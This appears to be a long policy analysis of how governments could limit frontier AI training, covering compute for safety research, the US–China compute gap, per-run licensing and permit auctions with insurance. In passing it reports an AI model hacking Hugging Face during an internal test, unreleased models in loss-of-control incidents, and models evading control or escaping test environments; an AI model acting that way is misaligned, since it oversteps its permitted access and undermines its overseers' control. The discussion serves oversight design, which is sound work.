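In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether the compute for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Gan considers a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. A regulator minimises the risk while ensuring that customers lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received over 18 months.

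Taking compute from customers causes no delay. Moving it to safety research at a steady rate within that budget raises the safety share to 14.8% and cuts the risk from 75% to 57.7%. Concentrating the extra safety research in the early months cuts the risk to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the risk by at most another 0.9 percentage points at this budget.

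Moving compute from capability research reduces the hazard by 25% more per unit than moving it from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to accumulate before each advance. But it also delays better models and the end of development, when the compute used for development becomes available to customers. If customers can then use nearly all of the company's compute, this delay loses a lot, and taking compute from customers sacrifices less. If they can use less than 63.5% of it, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less.

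That break-even share is sensitive to the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, taking safety compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much customers could use later. The illustrative company in Larsen and Dean's proposal is just above that point, with about 66%. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, which show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and internal work. On those figures, capping capability research is a better way to free compute for safety than rationing customers further.

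The comparison leaves out how rivals would react, and it measures customers' losses with an index rather than in money. If safety work also makes models more capable, a regulator who fixes the shares in advance without knowing this can end up with a risk 5.9 percentage points higher than one who knew.

### What a year of delay costs

The same kind of model can roughly estimate the cost of delay. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research followed by normal development costs customers 4.7% of the value of five years of AI services, but 51% of the value of the first two years. The five-year loss is small because services grow so quickly that the later years make up most of the total. If the 18-month period lasted 36 months, Gan's safer policy would cost customers 43% of the five-year value instead of 13%.

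The cost of a training limit to the whole economy depends on how much growth AI brings. If better models added one percentage point a year to growth, a one-year delay that was never made up would lower output by about 1% in every later year, or $1.2 trillion a year in a world economy of $120 trillion. The limit would cost less than that if people kept finding new uses for existing models.

The harm from lives lost to delay could be larger. On Carlsmith's estimates, discussed earlier, a year's delay must cut the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. Gan's model suggests that it could, even for someone who puts the risk at full speed at only 5%. If the model's results are scaled down in proportion to that baseline, a year's pause at the start would lower the risk to about 1.9%, a reduction of roughly 3 points. If safety research were a quarter as productive, the reduction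 would be about 1 point, at the upper end of Carlsmith's range. Disagreements about delay may therefore be less about the size of the danger than about what researchers would achieve with the extra time.

Limiting training runs could lose the United States its lead over China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an October analysis for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the country can slow down and stay ahead because its main advantage is compute, and it has about nine times as much as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The American laboratory could then match the Chinese laboratory's pace with less than a third of its compute and spend the rest on safety and security, or keep research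 at twice China's level and extend its lead.

Slowing down may also delay AI development less than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and Parrack thinks a steadier pace could avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give laboratories time to protect themselves against spies, who could otherwise wipe out a lead of a few months overnight.

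Other estimates of the advantage in compute are similar. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gave a ratio of ten in November 2025, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gave about seven a year later. By the same reasoning, a ratio of seven would mean American research is about 1.7 times as fast, instead of 1.9.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, which could erase any single American laboratory's advantage. Parrack replies that even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. That would keep the United States from falling far behind in using AI, but it would not protect against a Chinese project that reaches much more capable models first.

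Export controls might also fail, which would shrink the compute advantage itself. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies catch up because American policymakers leave loopholes in the controls. A government that relies on Parrack's argument therefore has to enforce the controls for as long as it limits training.

The remaining danger is that the United States slows too much and loses its lead by accident. Setting research at twice China's level leaves a margin for error only if American officials know roughly how fast Chinese laboratories are advancing and companies can quickly return their spare compute to research. Parrack has in mind a limit on the compute laboratories use for research, which a government could relax as soon as China began to catch up. A fixed number of runs per year would give the government less room to respond.

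## Approval of each run by one regulator

A government that reviews large training runs one at a time sets a safety standard and allows every run that meets it, so it need not fix the number of runs in advance. Drug and aviation regulators work this way. A company may not sell a new medicine or airliner until officials have examined the evidence and agreed that it is safe enough. Two proposals apply this method to AI in detail. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) adapts the procedure the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts from the duty to notify a government about large runs and would gradually turn it into a duty to obtain consent.

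### From application to release

Under both schemes, a developer planning a training run above a compute threshold must apply to the regulator for approval before starting. A compute threshold can be applied at this stage because developers know the planned compute from the start. They often learn what a model can do only after training it, when someone may already have stolen it. Belfield accepts, though, that regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct.

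The size of a training run is a poor guide to whether it is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend using compute only to pick out models for closer examination. Regulators would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would exceed it. They would base decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities, because direct estimates of risk are still unreliable. Both licensing schemes fit this advice, since a large run can pass and a smaller one can fail. But neither would catch dangerous models that are too small to need an application, and Salvador lists the weakness of compute as a filter among the scheme's five main obstacles.

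In Salvador's scheme, the application describes the model, the timetable and how the developer expects the model's capabilities to progress. It also has to show that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. Belfield would ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear operators submit before building a plant. Security matters this early because anyone who steals the model will ignore conditions imposed later. When Belfield wrote, no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. A developer at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs.

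The regulator then authorises the run, perhaps with conditions, or refuses it. The developer has to make the case for the run, which does not start unless officials are convinced.

Checks continue during training. Developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and Salvador suggests estimating the capability of each one to see how predictable progress is. If a developer forecast that its model would find 10% of the security flaws in a test set by the halfway point of the run, but it finds 40%, officials could halt the run until the developer explains why the forecast behind their approval was wrong. They could do this without knowing what the finished model will do.

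Meanwhile the two sides prepare for the second decision. The regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one. To show that the model does not help amateurs make a biological weapon, for example, the developer might compare amateurs who have the model with others who have only a search engine. Drawing up the list during training lets officials respond to what they learn from the checkpoints. But it also lets the developer help design the tests it must pass, after it has already spent much of the money.

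After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If they meet the requirements, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states how the developer may use the model and what safety measures it must maintain. If they don't, Belfield would let the regulator ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data, so a refusal need not be final.

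### Power over training and power over release

A regulator that controls only release can't prevent harm a model does before release. In July 2026, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Developers can also use an unreleased model to speed up their own research, and Salvador lists unauthorised internal use first among the obstacles to enforcement. Power over training addresses these dangers, but officials must use it when they know least about the model. They know far more when they decide on release, but by then a refusal could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developer will press hard for approval.

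American policy has focused on the release of models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by leading companies, followed on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. Auditors may find problems during training, but a voluntary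 commitment does not give any official the power to refuse a run.

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers above a compute threshold to have their models federally tested before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Three newer proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

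Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a true licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of three bills and contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both rely on independent organisations to test the models.

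The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards before internal as well as public use. The sponsors also want civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Compute is one such input, so CAISI could in principle cap the compute used in training.

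Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers will by then need about a fifth of today's compute to get the same result. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also outlines a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. The government could block risky training runs, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

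| Proposal | Power over training | Power over release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador | Approval of each run | Approval | Developer, checked by the regulator |
| Belfield | Risk assessment, later approval | Test results, later approval | Independent bodies, including government institutes |
| MONITOR Act | No approval of runs | Approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Limits on growth in capabilities or on inputs | Power to block | Government evaluators inside companies |
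| FRONTIER Act | No approval of runs | Power to block | Independent organisations |
| Amodei | Power to block; 60–90-day wait | Risk assessment and testing | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies |

None of these proposals fixes the number of runs. Amodei's wait comes closest, because it limits how often one generation of models can help build the next. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. A developer could still do any number of runs at once, or advance in steps too small for any model to count as much stronger. California's SB 27 also includes a lag of this kind, and in Gan's baseline model such a lag reduced risk the least of the six rules.

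However, reviewing each run can unintentionally limit the number of runs. Five teams that each need four months for a review can handle 15 runs a year. Epoch AI's projection for models above 10^26 FLOP implies nearly 60 new models a year from 2027 to 2030, which would take 19 such teams. With fewer teams, developers would have to queue and train in the order in which they applied. American nuclear licensing had no cap, but the regulator approved no new power reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and weak demand explain much of the gap.

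When reviews are prompt, it is an advantage not to fix the number of runs allowed. Lifland and colleagues point out that under rules based on assessed risk, a company with a strong safety case could go ahead, and researchers would have longer to use the resulting model for safety work. Once a cap was reached, it would block that run along with the dangerous ones.

### Who gets to train

The process favours developers who can pay for it. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of the price of a frontier run, since companies already assess risks when they plan one. That may be true at first, but nuclear licensing suggests that the cost can grow. NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million developing the information for its application, which ran to about 12,000 pages. Much of that money paid for engineering that any safe reactor would need.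 Still, the total is about what it cost to train Grok 4, so a review that expensive could double the price of a run.

Time may be a greater obstacle than money. The US nuclear regulator took about three and a half years to complete its safety evaluation of NuScale's design. xAI was founded in 2023 and released Grok 4 two years later. If xAI had needed a review of that length, its rivals would have been several generations ahead before it could start training.

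Newcomers would be at a disadvantage even if reviews were quick and free. Developers forecast what a large model will do by extrapolating from smaller ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. An established company can support its application with years of such results and with earlier runs that did no harm, which a newcomer doesn't have. An official who weighs this evidence properly will approve established companies more often, even without meaning to favour them.

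For this reason critics suspect that large companies want strict rules to keep competitors out. They call this regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. Axios reported that David Sacks applied the term to Amodei's November plan. One answer is to exempt companies that are not at the frontier, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to do so. Belfield adds that hardly anyone else can afford a frontier run. An exemption would protect a start-up that builds on other companies' models, but neither reply helps a well-funded newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier, as xAI did. A regulator could reduce that newcomer's disadvantage by publishing its tests and lending applicants evaluators to run them.

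### Who judges the risk

The officials who approve a run get most of their information from its developer. Aviation, the model for Salvador's scheme, shows the benefits and dangers of this arrangement. Salvador notes that American commercial aviation had suffered only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software involved in the crashes.

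AI officials would start from a weaker position than aviation regulators because a model's behaviour, unlike an aircraft's, does not follow from known physics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and allied groups told Senate leaders in September that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The groups want compulsory, independent audits and want the government to write the safety standards. Evaluators inside the companies would help, particularly if they had the same access as employees, as Amodei proposes, because they would see failed tests and internal arguments that do not appear in an application.

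Capture can also make rules too weak. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft put business interests first and might make it even harder to stop a dangerous model.

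Hashim's criticism is persuasive on training. A run whose main danger is that the model will help build a more dangerous one a year later poses no imminent risk, so the government could not have blocked it under the draft. The payment rule is also weak, because an evaluator who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient even when the fee is fixed. A regulator could avoid this by collecting the fees and assigning the evaluators itself. Amodei's outline a month later went further than the draft by giving the government power over risky training. Anthropic's position therefore gives some support to both complaints about capture, that the company wants rules strict enough to burden rivals and that it wants rules loose enough to suit itself. Legislators would do better to examine the terms of each proposal than to guess at the motive.

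Even officials with full information would find it hard to judge a run in advance. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss and its success rate on a set of programming problems, but reported that some other abilities remained hard to predict. Estimates of the danger also vary widely. In a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, put it at 0.38%. Months of debate hardly brought the two groups closer. A regulator that hired from both groups could have staff whose estimates of the risk differed by a factor of about eight.

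Tests on finished models cannot yet settle such disagreements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in a proposed federal framework depended on methods that did not yet exist. Salvador therefore wants researchers to improve evaluations, and policymakers to start defining what makes a model ready for release, well before licensing begins. Until they do, a regulator can more easily justify refusing a run because the developer's security is poor, or halting one because it has exceeded its forecast, than rejecting an application over an estimated probability of catastrophe.

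Few people can review training runs, and AI companies employ most of them. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, admits to being "far from an expert" and doubts that all of Congress has been paying attention. Charging a fee for each review would solve part of the problem. A fee of 1% of Grok 4's training cost would be $4.9 million, not much more than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges to review a full application for a new drug. At 60 runs a year, that would raise about $290 million, enough to employ nearly 600 specialists at $500,000 each. Hiring that many would still take years, and some would come from the safety teams whose work the regulator depends on.

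### The two kinds of error

A regulator can approve a run that does harm or refuse one that would have done good. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe, *D* the damage it would cause and *B* the benefit of the run. An official who gives equal weight to a dollar of damage and a dollar of lost benefit approves the run if

*p* < *B* / *D*

An official who weighs damage *w* times as heavily approves it only if

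*p* < *B* / (*w* × *D*)

A hypothetical run would bring $5 billion of benefits but could cause $500 billion of damage. The first official approves it if the chance of that damage is below 1%. If *w* is 10, the second official requires a chance below 0.1%.

Officials have reason to lean towards refusing runs, because the public can see the victims of a disaster, but the people who would have gained from a refused run seldom know it. American drug law grew out of such visible disasters. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had checked for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Thalidomide, which caused birth defects mostly outside the United States, led to a stricter law in 1962.

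Congress also had to decide what would happen if officials were slow. The 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to object to a drug. Frances Kelsey, who handled the American application for thalidomide, kept it off the market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. The 1962 law extended the period to 180 days. Legislators writing AI bills have to make the same choice. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays unreleased until the regulator approves it, so any delay postpones the release. The FRONTIER Act gives the government only a power to block, so a model can be released if officials don't act in time.

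A regulator that is too cautious can provoke a backlash. In the late 1980s, AIDS patients protested that the FDA was keeping treatments from dying people. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and approval times fell by about half over the following decade.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving bad drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. Their results suggest that the FDA's usual statistical standard for clinical trials, which allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass, was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. The best standard would have allowed a chance of 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, and only 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

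A strict regulator would probably do less harm with AI than with cancer drugs. A patient who dies waiting for a drug can never use it, whereas refusing a training run only delays most of its benefit if a safer run follows. A catastrophe could also harm people everywhere, including those who never used the model. But officials may not be strict. They would be blamed for losing ground to China as well as for a disaster, and companies that have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a run are much better organised than its possible victims. Outsiders could not easily tell whether officials were being strict or lenient. When estimates of *p* differ by a factor of ten, an official who demands a risk below 0.1% and one who accepts 1% can both defend the same decision, and a single regulator needs nobody else's agreement.

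## Auctioning a fixed number of permits

In an auction, officials decide how many permits to sell but not who gets to train. The government could also give the permits away, most likely to the companies that already train the largest models. Schwartz, in *Condensed Version of Marketable Permit Report*, advises against this. A company could charge as much for a permit it got free as for one it had bought, and would make more profit. Free permits would therefore enrich established companies, and newcomers would have to buy from rivals who have little reason to sell.

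### Charging the highest losing bid

Suppose four labs want one permit each and the government offers two. The figures are invented. A disaster would cost any of the labs $50 billion of its own money, so a permit is worth

expected profit − $50 billion × chance of disaster

where the chance is the lab's own estimate.

| Lab | Expected profit | Lab's own estimate of the risk | Value of a permit to the lab |
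|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | 1% | $9.5 billion |
| B | $11 billion | 5% | $8.5 billion |
| C | $12 billion | 10% | $7 billion |
| D | $13 billion | 15% | $5.5 billion |

Each lab submits one sealed bid. The two highest bidders win and each pay the highest losing bid. If all four labs bid what a permit is worth to them, A and B win and each pay C's bid of $7 billion.

No lab can do better by bidding more or less than a permit is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If B bid $7.5 billion, it would still win and pay $7 billion. If it bid $6 billion, it would lose a permit worth $8.5 billion to it that it could have bought for $7 billion. C could win by bidding $9 billion, but it would then pay B's bid of $8.5 billion for a permit worth $7 billion to it.

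This reasoning fails for a developer that wants several permits, because a low bid for the second can reduce the price of the first. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (1998) showed that bidders who want two units should bid their full value for the first and often less for the second. Suppose two permits are for sale. One developer values its first permit at $9 billion and its second at $8 billion, and two rivals bid $6 billion and $3 billion. If the developer bids its full values, it wins both permits at $6 billion each and gains $5 billion. If it bids for only one, it pays $3 billion and gains $6 billion, and the other permit goes to a rival that values it less. Limiting each developer to one permit avoids the problem. Issuing permits for small amounts of compute makes it more likely, since a big lab would want many of them.

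Sealed bids also make it harder for rivals to collude. Klemperer (2002) describes an open German spectrum auction in 1999 in which Mannesmann and T-Mobil each left half of the blocks to the other, and bidding ended after two rounds at a low price. A handful of leading labs could still agree beforehand to split the permits in a sealed auction, but they couldn't signal the deal through their bids.

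### Why optimists win

The two labs that worry least about a disaster have won the auction, and their projects are the least valuable. A and B expect to earn $21 billion between them, whereas C and D would have earned $25 billion. If A's estimate of the risk is low because A is careful, it deserves to win. But a careful lab and a complacent one can submit the same bid, so the government can't tell them apart from the bid alone.

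Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. Janssen and Karamychev (2007), in *Selection effects in auctions for monopoly rights*, compare winning a licence for an uncertain market to winning a lottery ticket. The least risk-averse firm wins, then sets a higher price or quantity than an average firm would. The trait that wins the auction also affects what the winner does next. Likewise, a lab that puts the risk at 1% will probably spend less on precautions than one that puts it at 15%.

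The auction favors optimists in a way that resembles the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the one with the highest estimate tends to win and then find it has paid too much. Suppose the four labs' runs are equally risky, and the best estimate of that risk is the average of their opinions, 7.75%. A permit is then worth $6.1 billion to A, which paid $7 billion and so loses about $0.9 billion on average. B still gains $0.1 billion. If all four labs had used the same estimate, C and D would have won.

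The difference is who suffers from the error. An oil company that overbids loses its own money, so experienced bidders learn to bid less. If a disaster would do $450 billion of damage to other people, A's run imposes an expected external harm of about $35 billion, some 40 times its own expected loss. Even a lab that fully corrected for the winner's curse would count only its own $50 billion. It may not correct at all if it thinks the other labs are wrong about the risk, since it would then learn nothing new from their low bids.

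### Letting others estimate the risk

A government can replace the labs' risk estimates by making each lab insure against its $50 billion loss at a premium based on independent evaluators' estimates. The government would also have to limit the lab's liability to that sum, or larger claims could still ruin an insured lab. Each lab then bids its expected profit minus the premium, so its own estimate of the risk no longer affects its bid.

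| Lab | Evaluators' estimate of the risk | Premium | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| B | 8% | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| C | 4% | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| D | 6% | $3 billion | $10 billion |

C and D now win, and again pay $7 billion each. If the evaluators are right and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 19% to 10%. The improvement comes from the evaluators disagreeing with the labs about which runs are safest, since otherwise the same two labs would have won as before.

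A single mistake by the evaluators can undo much of this. If they put B's risk at 1% instead of 8%, its premium falls to $0.5 billion, it bids $10.5 billion and it wins, leaving C and D tied for the other permit. Any estimate below 2% would also let B win. With many bidders, the winners will tend to be the labs whose risk the evaluators have underestimated, so the auction still selects for optimism, now on the part of the evaluators.

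B gains $0.5 billion from the error, so it would be willing to spend part of that on finding a lenient evaluator. As with licensing, the government should choose the evaluators, and should use several. If two of three put B's risk at 8% and the third puts it at 1%, B loses whether the premium is based on their average or their median. Commercial insurers would have a reason to be accurate because their own money would be at stake. But if labs could choose their insurer, each would buy from the one with the lowest estimate.

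A bond is a sum that the developer deposits before the run and forfeits if the run causes a disaster. It gives the developer something to lose, but the developer still judges how likely the loss is. If each lab had to post a bond that raised its possible loss from $50 billion to $100 billion, the bids would fall to $9 billion, $6 billion and $2 billion, and D would drop out. A and B would still win, by a wider margin. If the labs could somehow bear $500 billion of damage in full, only A would bid, although the evaluators consider its run the most dangerous. A larger stake discourages runs but makes the outcome depend more on the developers' own estimates of the risk. Bonds may work better for smaller failures, such as a model escaping from its test environment, because these happen often enough to show whether a lab's estimates are accurate, although the lab would then have a reason to conceal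 such failures.

A regulator can limit how dangerous a winner can be by screening labs before the auction, as in the licensing schemes described earlier. Without insurance, a rule that admits only labs with an evaluated risk below 10% excludes A, but B and C still outbid D because they are more optimistic. A limit of 7% leaves only C and D, which get the two permits for free unless the government sets a minimum price.

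The government can also score bids partly on safety, for example with

score = bid − *w* × evaluated risk in percentage points

With the uninsured bids from the first table, C and B win if *w* is $1 billion, and C and D win if it is $2 billion. Bidding honestly remains best if each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. When *w* is $2 billion, C pays $0.5 billion and D pays $4.5 billion. D pays $4 billion more because it is two percentage points riskier.

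Ideally, *w* would equal the expected harm to others from each percentage point of risk. If a disaster would do $450 billion of damage to others, that is $4.5 billion per point. At that weight even C's score is far below zero, so a government should sell no permits unless it expects the runs to bring the public large benefits. Scoring requires officials to state what they think a reduction in risk is worth, but an error by the evaluators can still change who wins.

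Developers could also compete through their spending on safety. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose an all-pay auction, in which losers as well as winners bear the cost of their bids. The bid is what a developer spends on making its model comply with a safety standard. Every model that meets the minimum may go on the market. The regulator then pairs these models at random and gives the developer of the more compliant one an extra reward, such as a tax credit. With only a minimum standard, developers would spend just enough to meet it. With the reward, a developer's best choice is to spend

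*p* + *v* × *F*(*v*) − ∫₀^*v* *F*(*z*) d*z*

Here *p* is the cost of meeting the minimum, *v* is the reward's value to the developer, and *F*(*z*) is the share of rivals that value the reward at less than *z*. If rivals' values are spread evenly between zero and $1 billion, a developer that values the reward at $1 billion spends $0.5 billion above the minimum, and one that values it at $0.5 billion spends $0.125 billion above the minimum.

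Bornstein and colleagues calculate that the auction would raise spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%. Both figures come from assumed distributions of the value of deployment and of the reward, not from observed behaviour. They also assume that regulators can measure compliance on a single scale and that spending more always increases it. They tested the second assumption on image classifiers, which became fairer between racial groups when the training data contained more of the minority group, but this is weak evidence about preventing catastrophes.

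Their auction also determines which models developers may deploy, not which they may train, and it doesn't limit how many. A government could adapt it by giving a fixed number of training permits to the labs that spend the most on safety. The money would then pay for safety work instead of going to the treasury. But the labs that value permits most would still spend the most, and without compulsory insurance those are labs A and B.

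### When a developer cannot pay for the damage

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. As a result, people and companies in this position engage in too many risky activities and take too little care. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and then spend too little on safety.

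The same applies to a lab with $50 billion whose run could do $500 billion of damage. A precaution that lowers the risk by one percentage point would cut expected damage by $5 billion, but the lab's own expected loss by only $0.5 billion. An auction makes this worse by favouring bidders with little to lose. A start-up that has $5 billion, expects a profit of $10 billion and puts the risk at 15% would bid $9.25 billion. If it joined the four labs in the auction, it would win a permit ahead of B, although it is as worried as D and would earn less. A rich company could get the same advantage by placing the run in a subsidiary with few assets.

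Shavell found that developers in this position would not voluntarily buy enough insurance. The person with $30,000 who buys full cover against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that the victims would otherwise bear. Someone who cares only about average gains and losses will therefore buy no cover, and a cautious person will buy it only if their assets exceed a certain level, so insurance would have to be compulsory.

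Insurance for the full $500 billion would in theory make labs consider everyone's losses. But on the evaluators' figures, C's premium would be $20 billion and D's $30 billion, far more than either expects to earn, so neither would train. That is the right outcome unless C's run brings other people at least $8 billion of benefits, or D's at least $17 billion. Insurers' assets are limited too, and an insurer with $50 billion could profit from selling such policies too cheaply because it could not pay most of a $500 billion claim.

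Insurance also gives a developer less reason to be careful unless the premium depends on how careful the developer is. An insurer can check whether a lab has installed security equipment more easily than whether its staff act on warnings. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, considers requiring minimum assets instead, and warns that this can exclude people whose activities would have been worthwhile. A minimum of $50 billion would exclude careful start-ups as well as reckless ones.

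Holding developers liable only for negligence can improve their precautions even when they have limited assets. Suppose a precaution costs $1.5 billion and lowers the risk of disaster from 4% to 2%. A lab that is liable for every disaster would reduce its own expected losses by only $1 billion, so it would not take the precaution. If taking the precaution freed the lab from liability, it would save $2 billion, so it would take it. However, courts or regulators would have to define sufficient care, and the government would still have to limit the number of runs because the lab would ignore the remaining 2% risk when bidding. Qualification and scoring are less affected by limited assets, because they can exclude a dangerous bidder however little it has to lose.

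### Paying to keep a rival out

A lab's bid can also include what it would pay to stop a rival from training. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyses sales in which a buyer's success harms the other buyers. Suppose two labs compete for one permit, and each would earn $12 billion from training but lose $15 billion if the other trained. Winning is $27 billion better than losing, so both bid $27 billion. The winner pays $27 billion to earn $12 billion, and the loser loses $15 billion to its rival's training, so each ends up $15 billion worse off than if the government had sold no permit.

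The seller can earn even more by not selling. It offers to keep the permit if both labs pay it $15 billion, and threatens to give the permit to the other lab if only one refuses. Both pay, and it collects $30 billion. In general, if the seller knows what each buyer stands to gain and lose, its highest possible revenue is

sum of each buyer's worst possible loss + the larger of zero and *G*

*G* is the largest net gain from any sale, meaning the winner's profit minus the losses its win causes the other buyers. Here *G* is 12 − 15 = −3, so a sale would reduce the revenue by $3 billion.

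Jehiel and colleagues were thinking of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that another country might buy them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear arsenal and received large payments from both. In 1994 American support included $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling weapons, and Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt.

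The result also holds in a weaker form when buyers keep their circumstances secret. In one example, each of two buyers would make a profit between 0 and 1 from winning the item, and would do the other harm between 0 and 1. The seller earns most by selling only to a buyer whose profit exceeds 0.75, so there is no sale 56% of the time. Even a buyer with no chance of winning pays 0.375. The expected revenue is about 1.11, more than the item could be worth to anyone.

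A government could hardly copy this scheme. It would have to convince each lab that refusing to pay would put the permit in its most feared rival's hands, and that threat conflicts with the aim of reducing dangerous runs. The model also covers only one item, and its calculation omits harm to outsiders unless the seller counts that harm as its own. But the lab employees who called for pacing in July 2026 described intense pressure not to slow down alone, so fear of rivals could account for much of what labs bid. A high permit price is therefore poor evidence that the runs are valuable or that the government should allow more of them.

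The desire to exclude rivals also favours companies that are already established. Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011), in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services*, give a simple model of a monopolist that owns *M* licences and bids against newcomers for one more. If each licence earns π₁ under monopoly and π₂ with two competitors, a newcomer will pay up to π₂. The monopolist will pay up to

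π₂ + (*M* + 1) × (π₁ − π₂)

If a monopolist holds two licences and the government auctions a third, each licence might earn $10 billion if the monopolist wins and $6 billion if a newcomer does. The monopolist would then bid up to $18 billion, the difference between earning $30 billion on three licences and $12 billion on two. It outbids every newcomer, even one that would use the licence somewhat better, and pays only $6 billion. If the government reserved the licence for newcomers, competition among them would also push the price to $6 billion, so the government would lose no revenue.

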